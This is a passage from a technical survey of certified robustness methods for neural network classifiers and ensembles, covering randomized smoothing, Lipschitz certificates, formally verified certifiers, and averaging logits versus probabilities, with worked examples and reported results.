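where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$.

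The proof works because moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. With two classes, the worst possible base classifier is the one whose winning share falls fastest as the cloud moves. It turns out to have a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and its winning share after the move is

$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

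In the example, this share falls from 0.9 to about 0.75 at a distance of 0.3 and reaches one half at 0.64. A linear classifier appears in the proof only as the worst case. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a soft-voting ensemble or a system that sums probabilities over superclasses.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone.

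### Sampling and its cost

For a neural network, nobody can compute the shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to estimate its share. From the second count they compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with probability 99.9%, and use one minus that bound as the upper bound on $p_B$. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the winner, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

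The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993$, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Using ten times as many samples would raise this limit only slightly.

Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on one graphics card. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of the test images correctly, and 49% were both labeled correctly and certified at a radius of 0.5. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. With $\sigma=1$, accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

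The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so a user who deploys the original network $f$ has no certificate for it. Each prediction by $g$ requires classifying many noisy copies of the input. Often 100 copies are enough, which took 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the system then abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. The base classifier $f$ also has to work well on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with noise.

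### Averaging probabilities instead of votes

A smoothed classifier is itself an aggregate, in effect hard voting over infinitely many altered copies of the input. It can average softmax probabilities instead, which sometimes changes the predicted class, as it does for ensembles. If $P_A(x)$ is the probability of class or superclass $A$, possibly already averaged over an ensemble, define

$$H_A(x)=\mathbb E\bigl[P_A(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

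Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that others published shortly after their own. For any function with values between 0 and 1, averaging over Gaussian noise and then applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives a function that changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. $P_A$ and $P_B$ are such functions. $\Phi^{-1}(H_A)$ can therefore fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(H_B)$ can rise, by at most $r/\sigma$ over a distance $r$, so $A$ stays ahead of $B$ within

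$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(H_A)-\Phi^{-1}(H_B)\bigr).$$

This is the same formula, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. No step uses the logits, so the exponentials and the separate softmax denominators make no difference. Randomized smoothing can therefore certify robustness after softmax aggregation without a linear decision function, but it requires replacing the model with its smoothed version.

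### Certifying the confidence

In a majority vote, a prediction with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) therefore certifies that the average probability stays above a chosen threshold.

The average alone gives a weak certificate. Suppose a two-class network assigns the winning class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. Although the scores don't vary, a certificate that uses only their average must allow for a classifier that outputs 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the others.

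Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores. They choose levels $0=s_0<s_1<\dots<s_n$ and estimate the share $q_j$ of copies that score at least $s_j$. After a move of length $r$, the average is still at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_j)-\frac r\sigma\Bigr).$$

Each term applies the vote-share argument to the yes/no question of whether the score reaches $s_j$. With exact shares, the network that always outputs 0.55 gets an infinite radius. With 100,000 samples, $\sigma=0.5$ and an error probability of 0.1%, this method guarantees that the average stays above one half up to a radius of about 0.58, compared with 0.055 when using the average alone.

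On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution-based bound certified clearly more images than the bound based on the average, for instance at a radius of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the radius from ordinary vote-based smoothing and the network's confidence, and many ImageNet images had a large radius but low confidence. They point out that their method doesn't make the confidence correct, so if a network is overconfident on an image, the certificate only proves that it stays overconfident on nearby inputs.

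### Votes and averages compared

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) compares certificates for the two kinds of smoothing. Certificates based on *differential privacy*, a theory that limits how much a change in the input can alter a random output, apply to averaged softmax probabilities, but so do the formula above and the bounds of Kumar and colleagues. The paper's claim that only the certificates based on differential privacy apply is therefore too strong.

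Their own certificate is an improved version of the earliest one from differential privacy. For softmax averages, its radius is always larger than its predecessor's, by up to five times. For votes, they report more than double the best previous radius in some cases. On ImageNet with $\sigma=3$, their method gave a median radius of 1.81, compared with 0.82 for the method of Cohen and colleagues, though the smoothed classifier was right on only 17% of the images.

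The comparison for votes uses a simplified formula, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which Cohen and colleagues also used in their experiments. It certifies nothing when the winning share is below one half. With shares of 0.4 and 0.1 and $\sigma=1$, it gives a radius of zero, while the full formula gives 0.51. No sound method can certify a larger radius from the same two shares than the full formula does, so the reported gains for votes must come from the simplification.

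Votes do have an advantage in sampling. Cullen and colleagues bound the sampling error of a softmax average with Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts about 0.006 from the average with 100,000 samples. This limits the certified radius to about $2.5\sigma$, compared with $3.8\sigma$ for a unanimous vote.

### A limit on how fast the margin can change

A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $K$ if its value changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the margin $m$ has constant $K$, it cannot reach zero within a distance of

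$$\frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

Once $K$ is known, a Lipschitz certificate for an input takes only one division per rival class, and it applies to the original network.

In the toy network, the margin at $x_0=0$ is 0.1 and its steepest slope is $-1$, so $K=1$ and the certified radius is 0.1. The true radius is infinite, because the margin is at least 0.1 for every real input. The certified radius is computed as if the margin kept falling at its fastest rate, but the margin falls that fast only between $-0.5$ and 0.

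For a larger network, the usual way to find $K$ is to multiply the operator norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's *operator norm* is the most it can lengthen a vector, as a factor, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the product is a valid constant. In the toy network, the input weights $(1,1)$ and the output weights $(1,-1)$ each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, which halves the certified radius to 0.05. Cohen and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be very loose on expressive networks, so most successful Lipschitz certificates come from networks trained to keep the constant small.

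### From the members to their average

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of $\tfrac12$ in every $\ell_p$ norm and that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers used 1, which is safe but makes certificates unnecessarily weak. Nair writes that Xu and colleagues reported $\tfrac14$ in 2022. That value is too small, so a certificate based on it could be false.

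*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the softmax's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\tfrac12$. The constant equals the largest possible variance of the entries of a vector $v$ of length 1, where entry $i$ has probability $p_i$. Numbers in an interval of width $w$ have a variance of at most $w^2/4$, and the entries of $v$ span at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most $\tfrac12$. The softmax approaches this bound when two classes share nearly all the probability equally.

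Now take an ensemble whose members' logit vectors have constants $K_1,\dots,K_T$ with mean $\bar K$. The softmax halves each constant, and averaging the members' probabilities averages the halves, so the averaged probability vector has constant $\bar K/2$. A difference between two entries can change $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the vector, which gives

$$\bigl|(P_A-P_B)(x)-(P_A-P_B)(x')\bigr|\ \le\ \frac{\bar K}{\sqrt2}\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

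With $\bar K=2$ and a lead of 0.6, the decision holds within a radius of 0.42. The older softmax constant of 1 would give 0.21.

This certificate is valid but wasteful for confident members. A lead in probability can't exceed 1, however large the margins are, while the bound assumes that the softmax is always at its steepest. It is better to bound the margins first and convert them afterwards. Take three two-class members with margins of 6, 5 and $-1$, each with a margin constant of 2. The average lead is 0.51 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the direct certificate has a radius of 0.51. Alternatively, at distance $r$ each margin has fallen by at most $2r$, and the first class wins as long as

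$$\tanh\frac{6-2r}{2}+\tanh\frac{5-2r}{2}+\tanh\frac{-1-2r}{2}>0 .$$

This holds up to $r\approx2.17$, more than four times as far.

Superclasses on a single network can be certified directly from the Lipschitz constant of the logits, even though their decision function contains sums of exponentials that a linear solver can't handle. The function is a difference of two log-sum-exps, each of which changes by at most the length of the change in its own group's logits. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant $K$, the difference has constant at most $\sqrt2K$, which is also the general bound for an ordinary margin between two logits. For the three dog breeds with logits of 1 and the wolf with a logit of 2, the lead is about 0.099, so with $K=1$ the answer stays "dog" within a radius of about 0.07.

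### Why piecewise linearity gets in the way

Exact solvers need piecewise-linear networks, but Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that piecewise linearity is a disadvantage for Lipschitz certificates.

A Lipschitz certificate can understate the distance to the decision boundary near a corner. Suppose the rival class occupies the quadrant where $x\le0$ and $y\le0$, and the network's margin is $\max\{x,y\}=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. At the point $(0.9,0.9)$ the margin is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9, but the nearest point of the quadrant is its corner, at a distance of 1.27. The points one unit from the quadrant form a curve that bends around the corner, while the points with a margin of 1 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle. Points between the curve and the lines are more than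 one unit from the quadrant, but their certified radius is less than 1.

The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Leino considers a corner where $d$ perpendicular boundaries meet, and the cube of side $\epsilon$ opposite the corner. The certificate cannot certify any point in the cube, but only the points within $\epsilon$ of the corner are non-robust. These non-robust points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten.

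If the margin equaled the distance to the rival region, its Lipschitz constant would still be 1 and the certificate would be exact. Leino proves that every decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce has an implementation with such a margin. In this sense, Lipschitz certificates are complete for Lipschitz functions in general but not for piecewise-linear networks. This completeness is weaker than a verifier's, because the designer can choose the function that produces the boundary.

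A ReLU network can approximate the curve with many short pieces, but it then uses neurons for certifiability that it could have used for classification. Leino suspects that such large networks may also generalize less well, and suggests using smooth activation functions instead.

### Certificates for sets of classes

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses Lipschitz constants to certify groups of classes. The certificate proves that, for some $k$ up to a chosen limit, the set of $k$ classes with the highest logits stays the same throughout the ball. A stricter version, *affinity robustness*, also requires this set to lie inside a group that the designer approved in advance.

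The approved groups were the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which have five classes each. The table shows results for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.141. A certified answer counts as correct if the true label is in the certified set.

| Guarantee | Correct and certified | Inputs without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Single class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| Set within one superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Any set of up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |

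Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each guarantee, so the gains come from both the training and the easier property. In the bottom row, 78% of the certified sets fell within a single superclass, although the training did not use the superclasses.

If the highest-scoring set lies inside one superclass, so does the class with the largest logit. The certificate therefore covers systems that report the superclass of the top class, but not systems that sum probabilities. In the wolf example, the top set contains only "wolf", but "dog" has the higher summed probability.

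### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Lipschitz certifiers can be wrong even though they are short programs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three ways to make an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues certify non-robust inputs. In one test, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The certifier then rated 98.42% of 10,000 digit images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

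The earlier design also has a mathematical weakness. It estimates operator norms by *power iteration*, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Leino and Fredrikson used the same technique for their superclass results.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against a formal specification. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and *Gram iteration*, which approaches the operator norm from above. Dafny checks the code itself, although the proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

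On a digit classifier trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the new program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3. The unverified certifier certified 95.76%, so its flaws matter little on a network that nobody has tampered with. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images is at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Each certificate took about 8 milliseconds once the program had computed the constants.

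The method works only for fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and this restriction hurts its results on harder images. On CIFAR-10, 35.95% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.141, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Classifier covered | Usual norm | Chance of a false certificate | Scale |
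|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT and mixed-integer solvers | Original | $\ell_\infty$ | None, apart from rounding and bugs | About 100,000 ReLUs |
| Relaxation and bound propagation | Original | $\ell_\infty$ | None, apart from rounding and bugs | Rarely beyond CIFAR-10 |
| Randomized smoothing | Smoothed | $\ell_2$ | Up to 0.1% per input in the experiments above | ImageNet |
| Lipschitz certificates | Original | $\ell_2$ | None, apart from rounding and bugs | Tiny-ImageNet |

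The scale given for relaxation comes from a 2023 assessment by Cullen and colleagues. Lipschitz certificates can run on networks of any size, but for large networks with ordinary training, the radius they certify is usually too small to be useful.

With a failure probability of 0.1% per input, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Collecting more samples doesn't remove this risk, but the user can choose a lower failure probability, which makes the radius slightly smaller.

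Certified radii in different norms are hard to compare. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. If all of them change by the same amount, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step on a scale of 255. The same radius allows a single value to change by half its range, which an $\ell_\infty$ certificate for $1/255$ doesn't cover. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of smoothing that needs neither Gaussian noise nor continuous inputs. Even so, Kumar and colleagues list $\ell_\infty$ robustness in high dimensions, the property most verifiers target, among the known limits of smoothing.

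## Aggregating before the softmax instead

Designers who can change the system can avoid the nonlinear decision function by combining the logits first and applying the softmax afterward, if at all. Verifiers for ReLU networks can then take the whole system as input. But the new system sometimes predicts a different class from the original, so designers have to test it as a new classifier.

### One wide network

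Suppose member $t$ of an ensemble computes its logits as $W_th_t+b_t$, where $h_t$ is the output of its last hidden layer. The average over $T$ members is

$$\bar z=\frac1T\,\bigl[\,W_1\ \ W_2\ \cdots\ W_T\,\bigr]\begin{bmatrix}h_1\\h_2\\ \vdots\\h_T\end{bmatrix}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_t .$$

Averaging before the softmax can be written as one affine layer applied to the hidden values of all members at once. In the construction Amir and colleagues describe, the members share an input layer and run side by side, with no connections between them, until the output layer averages their results. This gives an ordinary network with more neurons in each layer.

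Class $i$ beats class $j$ when

$$\bar z_i-\bar z_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(z_i^{(t)}-z_j^{(t)}\bigr)>0 .$$

This condition is linear, so a verifier can merge it into the last layer, as it does for a single classifier. The condition depends only on the members' margins between $i$ and $j$, so a third class can't change which of the two is ahead, although it can in soft voting.

### A different way to combine opinions

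The softmax of the mean logits is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. To see this, let $S_t$ be member $t$'s softmax denominator, so that $e^{z_i^{(t)}}=S_t\,p_i^{(t)}$. Then

$$e^{\bar z_i}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(e^{z_i^{(t)}}\bigr)^{1/T}=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}S_t\Bigr)^{1/T}\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_i^{(t)}\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

The factor that contains the denominators is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax:

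$$\mathrm{softmax}(\bar z)_i=\frac{\bigl(\prod_tp_i^{(t)}\bigr)^{1/T}}{\sum_k\bigl(\prod_tp_k^{(t)}\bigr)^{1/T}} .$$

Statisticians who combine expert forecasts call averaging logits before the softmax a *logarithmic opinion pool* and averaging probabilities a *linear opinion pool*. Soft voting is a linear pool, so switching to averaged logits changes the rule itself, not just its encoding.

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) notes that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Adding and averaging logits always select the same class, but adding produces more extreme probabilities. If five members of a two-class ensemble each give a class a probability of 0.9, averaging their logits also gives 0.9, while adding them gives 0.99998.

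The two pools can disagree even when no member is especially confident:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Linear pool | **0.360** | 0.285 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.243 | **0.585** | 0.172 |

The linear pool selects class 1, to which the second member assigns a probability near zero. The logarithmic pool selects class 2, which is not the most probable class under either member, because a probability near zero from any one member makes the product small.

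The better rule depends on why the members differ. If one member is right and nobody knows which, probability theory supports averaging the members' probabilities. If each member has seen different evidence, it supports multiplying them, provided that the evidence is independent once the class is known and that all classes were equally likely beforehand. Networks trained on the same images don't have independent evidence when they classify the same input, so the argument for multiplying their probabilities is weak.

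The result of a logarithmic pool also depends on whether the system groups classes before or after pooling. Suppose one member gives "poodle" 0.55, "terrier" 0.05 and "wolf" 0.40, and another gives them 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. Both members then give the superclass "dog" 0.60. Averaging the logits of the three classes gives each breed about 0.227 and "wolf" about 0.547, so "wolf" is still more probable than "dog" after the system adds up the breeds. If each member adds up its breeds before pooling, "dog" gets 0.60. A linear pool gives the same result in either order.

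### Superclass scores without exponentials

A designer can avoid the log-sum-exp of a superclass by scoring each group with the sum, the mean or the largest of its logits. The table compares these scores for three dog breeds and a wolf whose logit is 2, with the winner in brackets.

| Score of the group | Breeds at 1, 1, 1 | Breeds at 4, −3, −3 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 2.10 (dog) | 4.00 (dog) | Curved |
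| Sum of logits | 3 (dog) | −2 (wolf) | Linear |
| Mean logit | 1 (wolf) | −0.67 (wolf) | Linear |
| Largest logit | 1 (wolf) | 4 (dog) | Piecewise linear |

Summing logits is a poor choice when groups differ in size. A training loss based on probabilities doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, but shifting that level changes the sum for three dog breeds three times as much as the wolf's single logit. If every logit in the first column falls by 1, the dog sum becomes 0 and the wolf's logit becomes 1, so the answer changes from "dog" to "wolf".

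The mean logit avoids this problem but puts large, varied groups at a disadvantage. A network that recognises a poodle should give "poodle" a high logit and the other breeds low ones. If "poodle" has a logit of 10, the other 99 breeds have 0 and "wolf" has 1, the mean for the dogs is only 0.1. "Wolf" therefore scores higher than the dogs, even though the softmax gives "poodle" alone a probability of more than 99%.

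Scoring each superclass by its largest logit selects the superclass that contains the top class. This removes the advantage that large superclasses get from summing probabilities, but they keep a smaller one because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be high. If the logits were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average 0 for a superclass of one class, 0.85 for a superclass of three and 2.5 for a superclass of 100.

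The maximum stays piecewise linear because

$$\max\{a,b\}=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

A group of $n$ classes therefore needs $n-1$ extra ReLUs, which an exact solver can split like any others. The user can also leave the network unchanged and write the comparisons between individual logits into the property.

### Detection classes as a superclass

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, verify a property of this kind. They add $M$ "abstain" classes to an image classifier, which are meant to catch adversarial examples. The network handles an altered image correctly if it predicts either the true label $y$ or any of the abstain classes $a_1,\dots,a_M$. These classes form a superclass that the network scores by its largest logit. It is safe from a rival $k$ if

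$$\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\ \max\bigl\{z_y-z_k,\ z_{a_1}-z_k,\ \dots,\ z_{a_M}-z_k\bigr\}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Often no single one of these differences stays positive throughout the box, because different abstain classes may lead in different parts of it. Suppose two abstain classes lead the rival by $0.1+x$ and $0.1-x$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$. Each lead can fall to $-0.9$, but their mean is always 0.1, so the larger lead is always at least 0.1.

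The verifier therefore gives the differences nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and bounds the weighted average, which is a single linear property. Any choice of weights gives a sound bound, and Baharlouei and colleagues optimise the weights to get the best one. They do this for both interval bounds and β-CROWN.

With interval bounds on the last hidden layer, the weighted average loses no precision beyond what the intervals already lose. The differences are affine in the hidden values, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best weighted average has the same minimum over the box as the maximum.

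The designers could instead have added a layer that merges the abstain classes by taking their maximum. The new network would be equivalent, but the extra layer would make interval bounds looser. In a small example with 400 data points, interval bounds failed to verify 13 points on the original network and 21 on the one with the extra layer.

Baharlouei and colleagues report that using several abstain classes instead of one raised verified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on digits. But with ten abstain classes on CIFAR-10, ordinary training used only a few of them and the result was worse than with one, so they added a penalty for unused classes.

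The deep CIFAR-10 network with an abstain class also did worse on unaltered images. It failed to give the correct label for 56.44% of them, compared with 50.51% for a network trained with interval bounds and no abstain class. But a gradient attack with pixel changes of up to $8/255$ succeeded less often against it, on 60.29% of the images instead of 65.23%.

### Certificates for averaged logits

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) used Wong and Kolter's convex-relaxation verifier to certify ensembles of digit classifiers that average their members' outputs. They converted each member's convolutions into ordinary matrices and combined the members into one network, which the verifier could handle without changes. They describe the averaged vector as typically "a softmax or logits layer", but the verifier accepts only linear and ReLU layers,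 so the certificates almost certainly apply to averaged logits.

Each member specialised in resisting attacks on images of certain digits. In the best pair, one member covered 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the other covered the remaining digits. The table gives the share of test images certified for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Model | Certified | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained for all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
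| Two members, five digits each | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five members, two digits each | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten members, one digit each | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The average of the two specialists was far easier to certify than the specialist for 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 alone, which could be certified on only 38.1% of all test images.

The experiment shows that existing tools can certify averaged logits, but it provides little evidence about whether averaging caused the improvement. All members had the same architecture as the single network, so the ensemble of ten had ten times as many weights, and its members were also trained differently. Jonas and Evans did not compare it with ten identically trained members or with one network of the same total size. The choice of specialisms mattered. When the two members specialised in the digit that an attacker wants the network to predict, only 35.6% of the images could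 be certified.

A certificate for the average also proves that no single input in the box makes every member predict the same wrong class. If one did, all the margins against that class would be negative, and so would their mean. Jonas and Evans use this to certify a second type of ensemble, which rejects an input unless all its members agree. They report 77.3% for the best pair under this rule, although their theorem implies that the true figure is at least 78.1%.

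Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, show how to reuse the bounds on individual members. Suppose CROWN has proved that member $t$'s margin is at least $c_t+L_t^\top\Delta$ for every change $\Delta$ to the input. If the ensemble gives its members the weights $\alpha_t$, its margin over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ is at least

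$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_tc_t-\epsilon\,\Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_tL_t\Bigr\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms. The bound for the ensemble is therefore at least as good as the weighted average of the members' own bounds, and better if some of their sensitivities cancel. The verifier can process one member at a time, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of members.

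When choosing the weights, Zhang and colleagues discard training examples for which every member has a negative bound, arguing that no ensemble can help them. This is not always true, because members whose margins have opposite slopes, such as $0.5+2x$ and $0.5-2x$, can each have a negative bound while their average stays positive. The discarded share ranged from 0.07% (small changes to digits) to 14.11% (the larger changes to CIFAR-10 images). Discarding these examples affects only the choice of weights, so the final certificates remain valid.

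With 12 differently designed digit classifiers and pixel changes of up to 0.3, equal weights left 38.60% of the test images without a certificate for the correct class, and optimised weights left 36.61%. These figures are from the paper's table, but its introduction gives 36% and 34%.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues better isolates the effect of averaging, because all five members had the same architecture and differed only in which 80% of the pixels they used. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $2/255$, the individual members failed to certify between 54.73% and 55.11% of the images, and their equally weighted average failed on 53.61%. On digits, the average failed on 43.94%, more than the best member's 42.98%. Averaging similar networks therefore made at most a small difference.

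### The cost of a larger network

For exact solvers, the number of on/off patterns grows from $2^n$ for one member with $n$ ReLUs to $2^{Tn}$ for an ensemble of $T$ such members.

This quickly became a problem in tests by Amir and colleagues. Each of their digit classifiers had one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, so an ensemble of five had 150. Marabou failed to settle 35% of the ensemble queries within 24 hours. It timed out on only about 1% of the queries about joint errors of two members, even with a two-hour limit. The members ended in a softmax, and Amir and colleagues don't say whether they removed it for verification. They probably did, because according to Kovács and colleagues, Marabou doesn't support softmax layers.

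Memory can grow faster than the number of ReLUs. If a tool stores each combined layer as one full matrix, that matrix has $T^2$ times as many entries as one member's matrix for that layer. With five members, at least 80% of the entries are zeros, because the members aren't connected to each other. Converting convolutions into full matrices, as Jonas and Evans did, makes the matrices even larger.

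### Accuracy and calibration

The available comparisons suggest that averaging logits need not reduce accuracy. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines networks that each process one type of data, averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size. Averaging probabilities came second when the researchers first adjusted each network's confidence, and last when they didn't. These networks have different evidence, though, which is when multiplying probabilities makes most sense.

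The 2022 study on calibrated ensembles combined two models and found no clear difference between the methods. On data similar to the training data, each method's accuracy was within the others' confidence intervals.

It is less clear which rule is easier to certify. Jonas and Evans, like Zhang and colleagues, certify only averaged logits, so their results don't show how many certificates the same members would get with averaged probabilities.

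Designers also care about *calibration*, which means, for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that calibrated members don't necessarily produce a calibrated ensemble. It also proves that a calibrated ensemble can't perform better than its calibrated members do on average. If an ensemble does perform better, designers therefore need to adjust its confidence after combining the members.

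The usual way to adjust an ensemble's confidence is to divide the logits by a number called the *temperature*. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that doing this before averaging softmax outputs can change the predicted class. With averaged logits, a temperature shared by all members never changes the class, because it divides every mean logit by the same positive number. A designer can therefore adjust the ensemble's confidence after certification without invalidating the certificate for the class.

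In soft voting, the temperature determines how strongly a confident member counts. At very low temperatures, each member's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and soft voting becomes hard voting. At a high temperature $\tau$, the softmax is nearly linear:

$$p_i\approx\frac1K+\frac{1}{K\tau}\Bigl(z_i-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k\Bigr).$$

The subtracted mean is the same for every class, so at a high temperature soft voting selects the class with the highest mean logit, apart from near ties. For the margins 6, $-2$ and $-2$, the mean probability of the first class rises from 0.41 at the ordinary temperature of 1 to 0.515 at a temperature of 10. Soft voting therefore switches to the first class, which averaging the logits also selects.

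### A member with extreme logits

When a system averages logits, one member can override all the others. Suppose four members have margins of 3 in favour of class 1 and the fifth has a margin of $-13$. The mean margin is $-0.2$, so class 2 wins. Soft voting would choose class 1, with a mean probability of 0.76. The fifth member assigns class 1 a probability of about two in a million, which greatly lowers a geometric mean.

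Amir and colleagues warn that an attack on an averaging ensemble may therefore succeed by fooling a single member by a large margin. They wanted attacks that fool several members at once, so they flattened each member's contribution to the attack's objective once that member was wrong.

Rescaling the members' logits is the simplest remedy. Multiplying a network's logits by ten doesn't change its predictions or its robustness, but it gives the network ten times as much weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each member's logits by a constant that reflects the typical size of its margins. The division merges into the last layer, so it adds no work for the verifier. It prevents a member from dominating on every input, but a member can still have an unusually large margin on a particular input.

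*Clipping* limits the influence of a member on every input. It replaces a value $u$ that lies outside $[-c,c]$ with the nearest end of that range, and two ReLUs can compute it exactly:

$$\mathrm{clip}(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u+c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-c)-c .$$

With $c=3$, the fifth member's margin becomes $-3$ and the mean rises to 1.8, so class 1 wins. Clipping the margins 6, $-2$ and $-2$ gives 3, $-2$ and $-2$, so class 2 wins. Both decisions agree with soft voting because the clipped margin is a piecewise-linear approximation of the sigmoid.

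With more than two classes, the designer should subtract each member's mean logit before clipping, because otherwise the result would depend on an arbitrary constant added to all the logits. With five members and ten classes, clipping adds 100 ReLUs. It can also create ties, because a member gives the same score to any two classes whose logits are above the limit. Neither Jonas and Evans nor Zhang and colleagues used clipping, so their results don't show how it affects certification.

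Joint training doesn't prevent extreme logits by itself. A loss that depends only on the mean logits stays the same if one member's logit rises by 100 and another's falls by 100. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports a related effect in a network that decodes speech from brain recordings and was trained by averaging its logits over several recordings. On single recordings, the network's logits became much larger than its accuracy justified, and its calibration was substantially worse than with a separate loss for each recording, though its accuracy was comparable or better on two of the tasks.

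Including the certified bound in the loss gives better control because it penalises the ensemble's sensitivity to changes in the input. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks one after another, each to improve the certified margin of the ensemble so far. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the share of images without a certificate fell from 39.8% with one network to 34.6% with all five, compared with 36.61% for 12 separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $2/255$, it fell from 51.18% to 49.55%, about the same as the 49.51% for 11 separately trained networks. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three networks.
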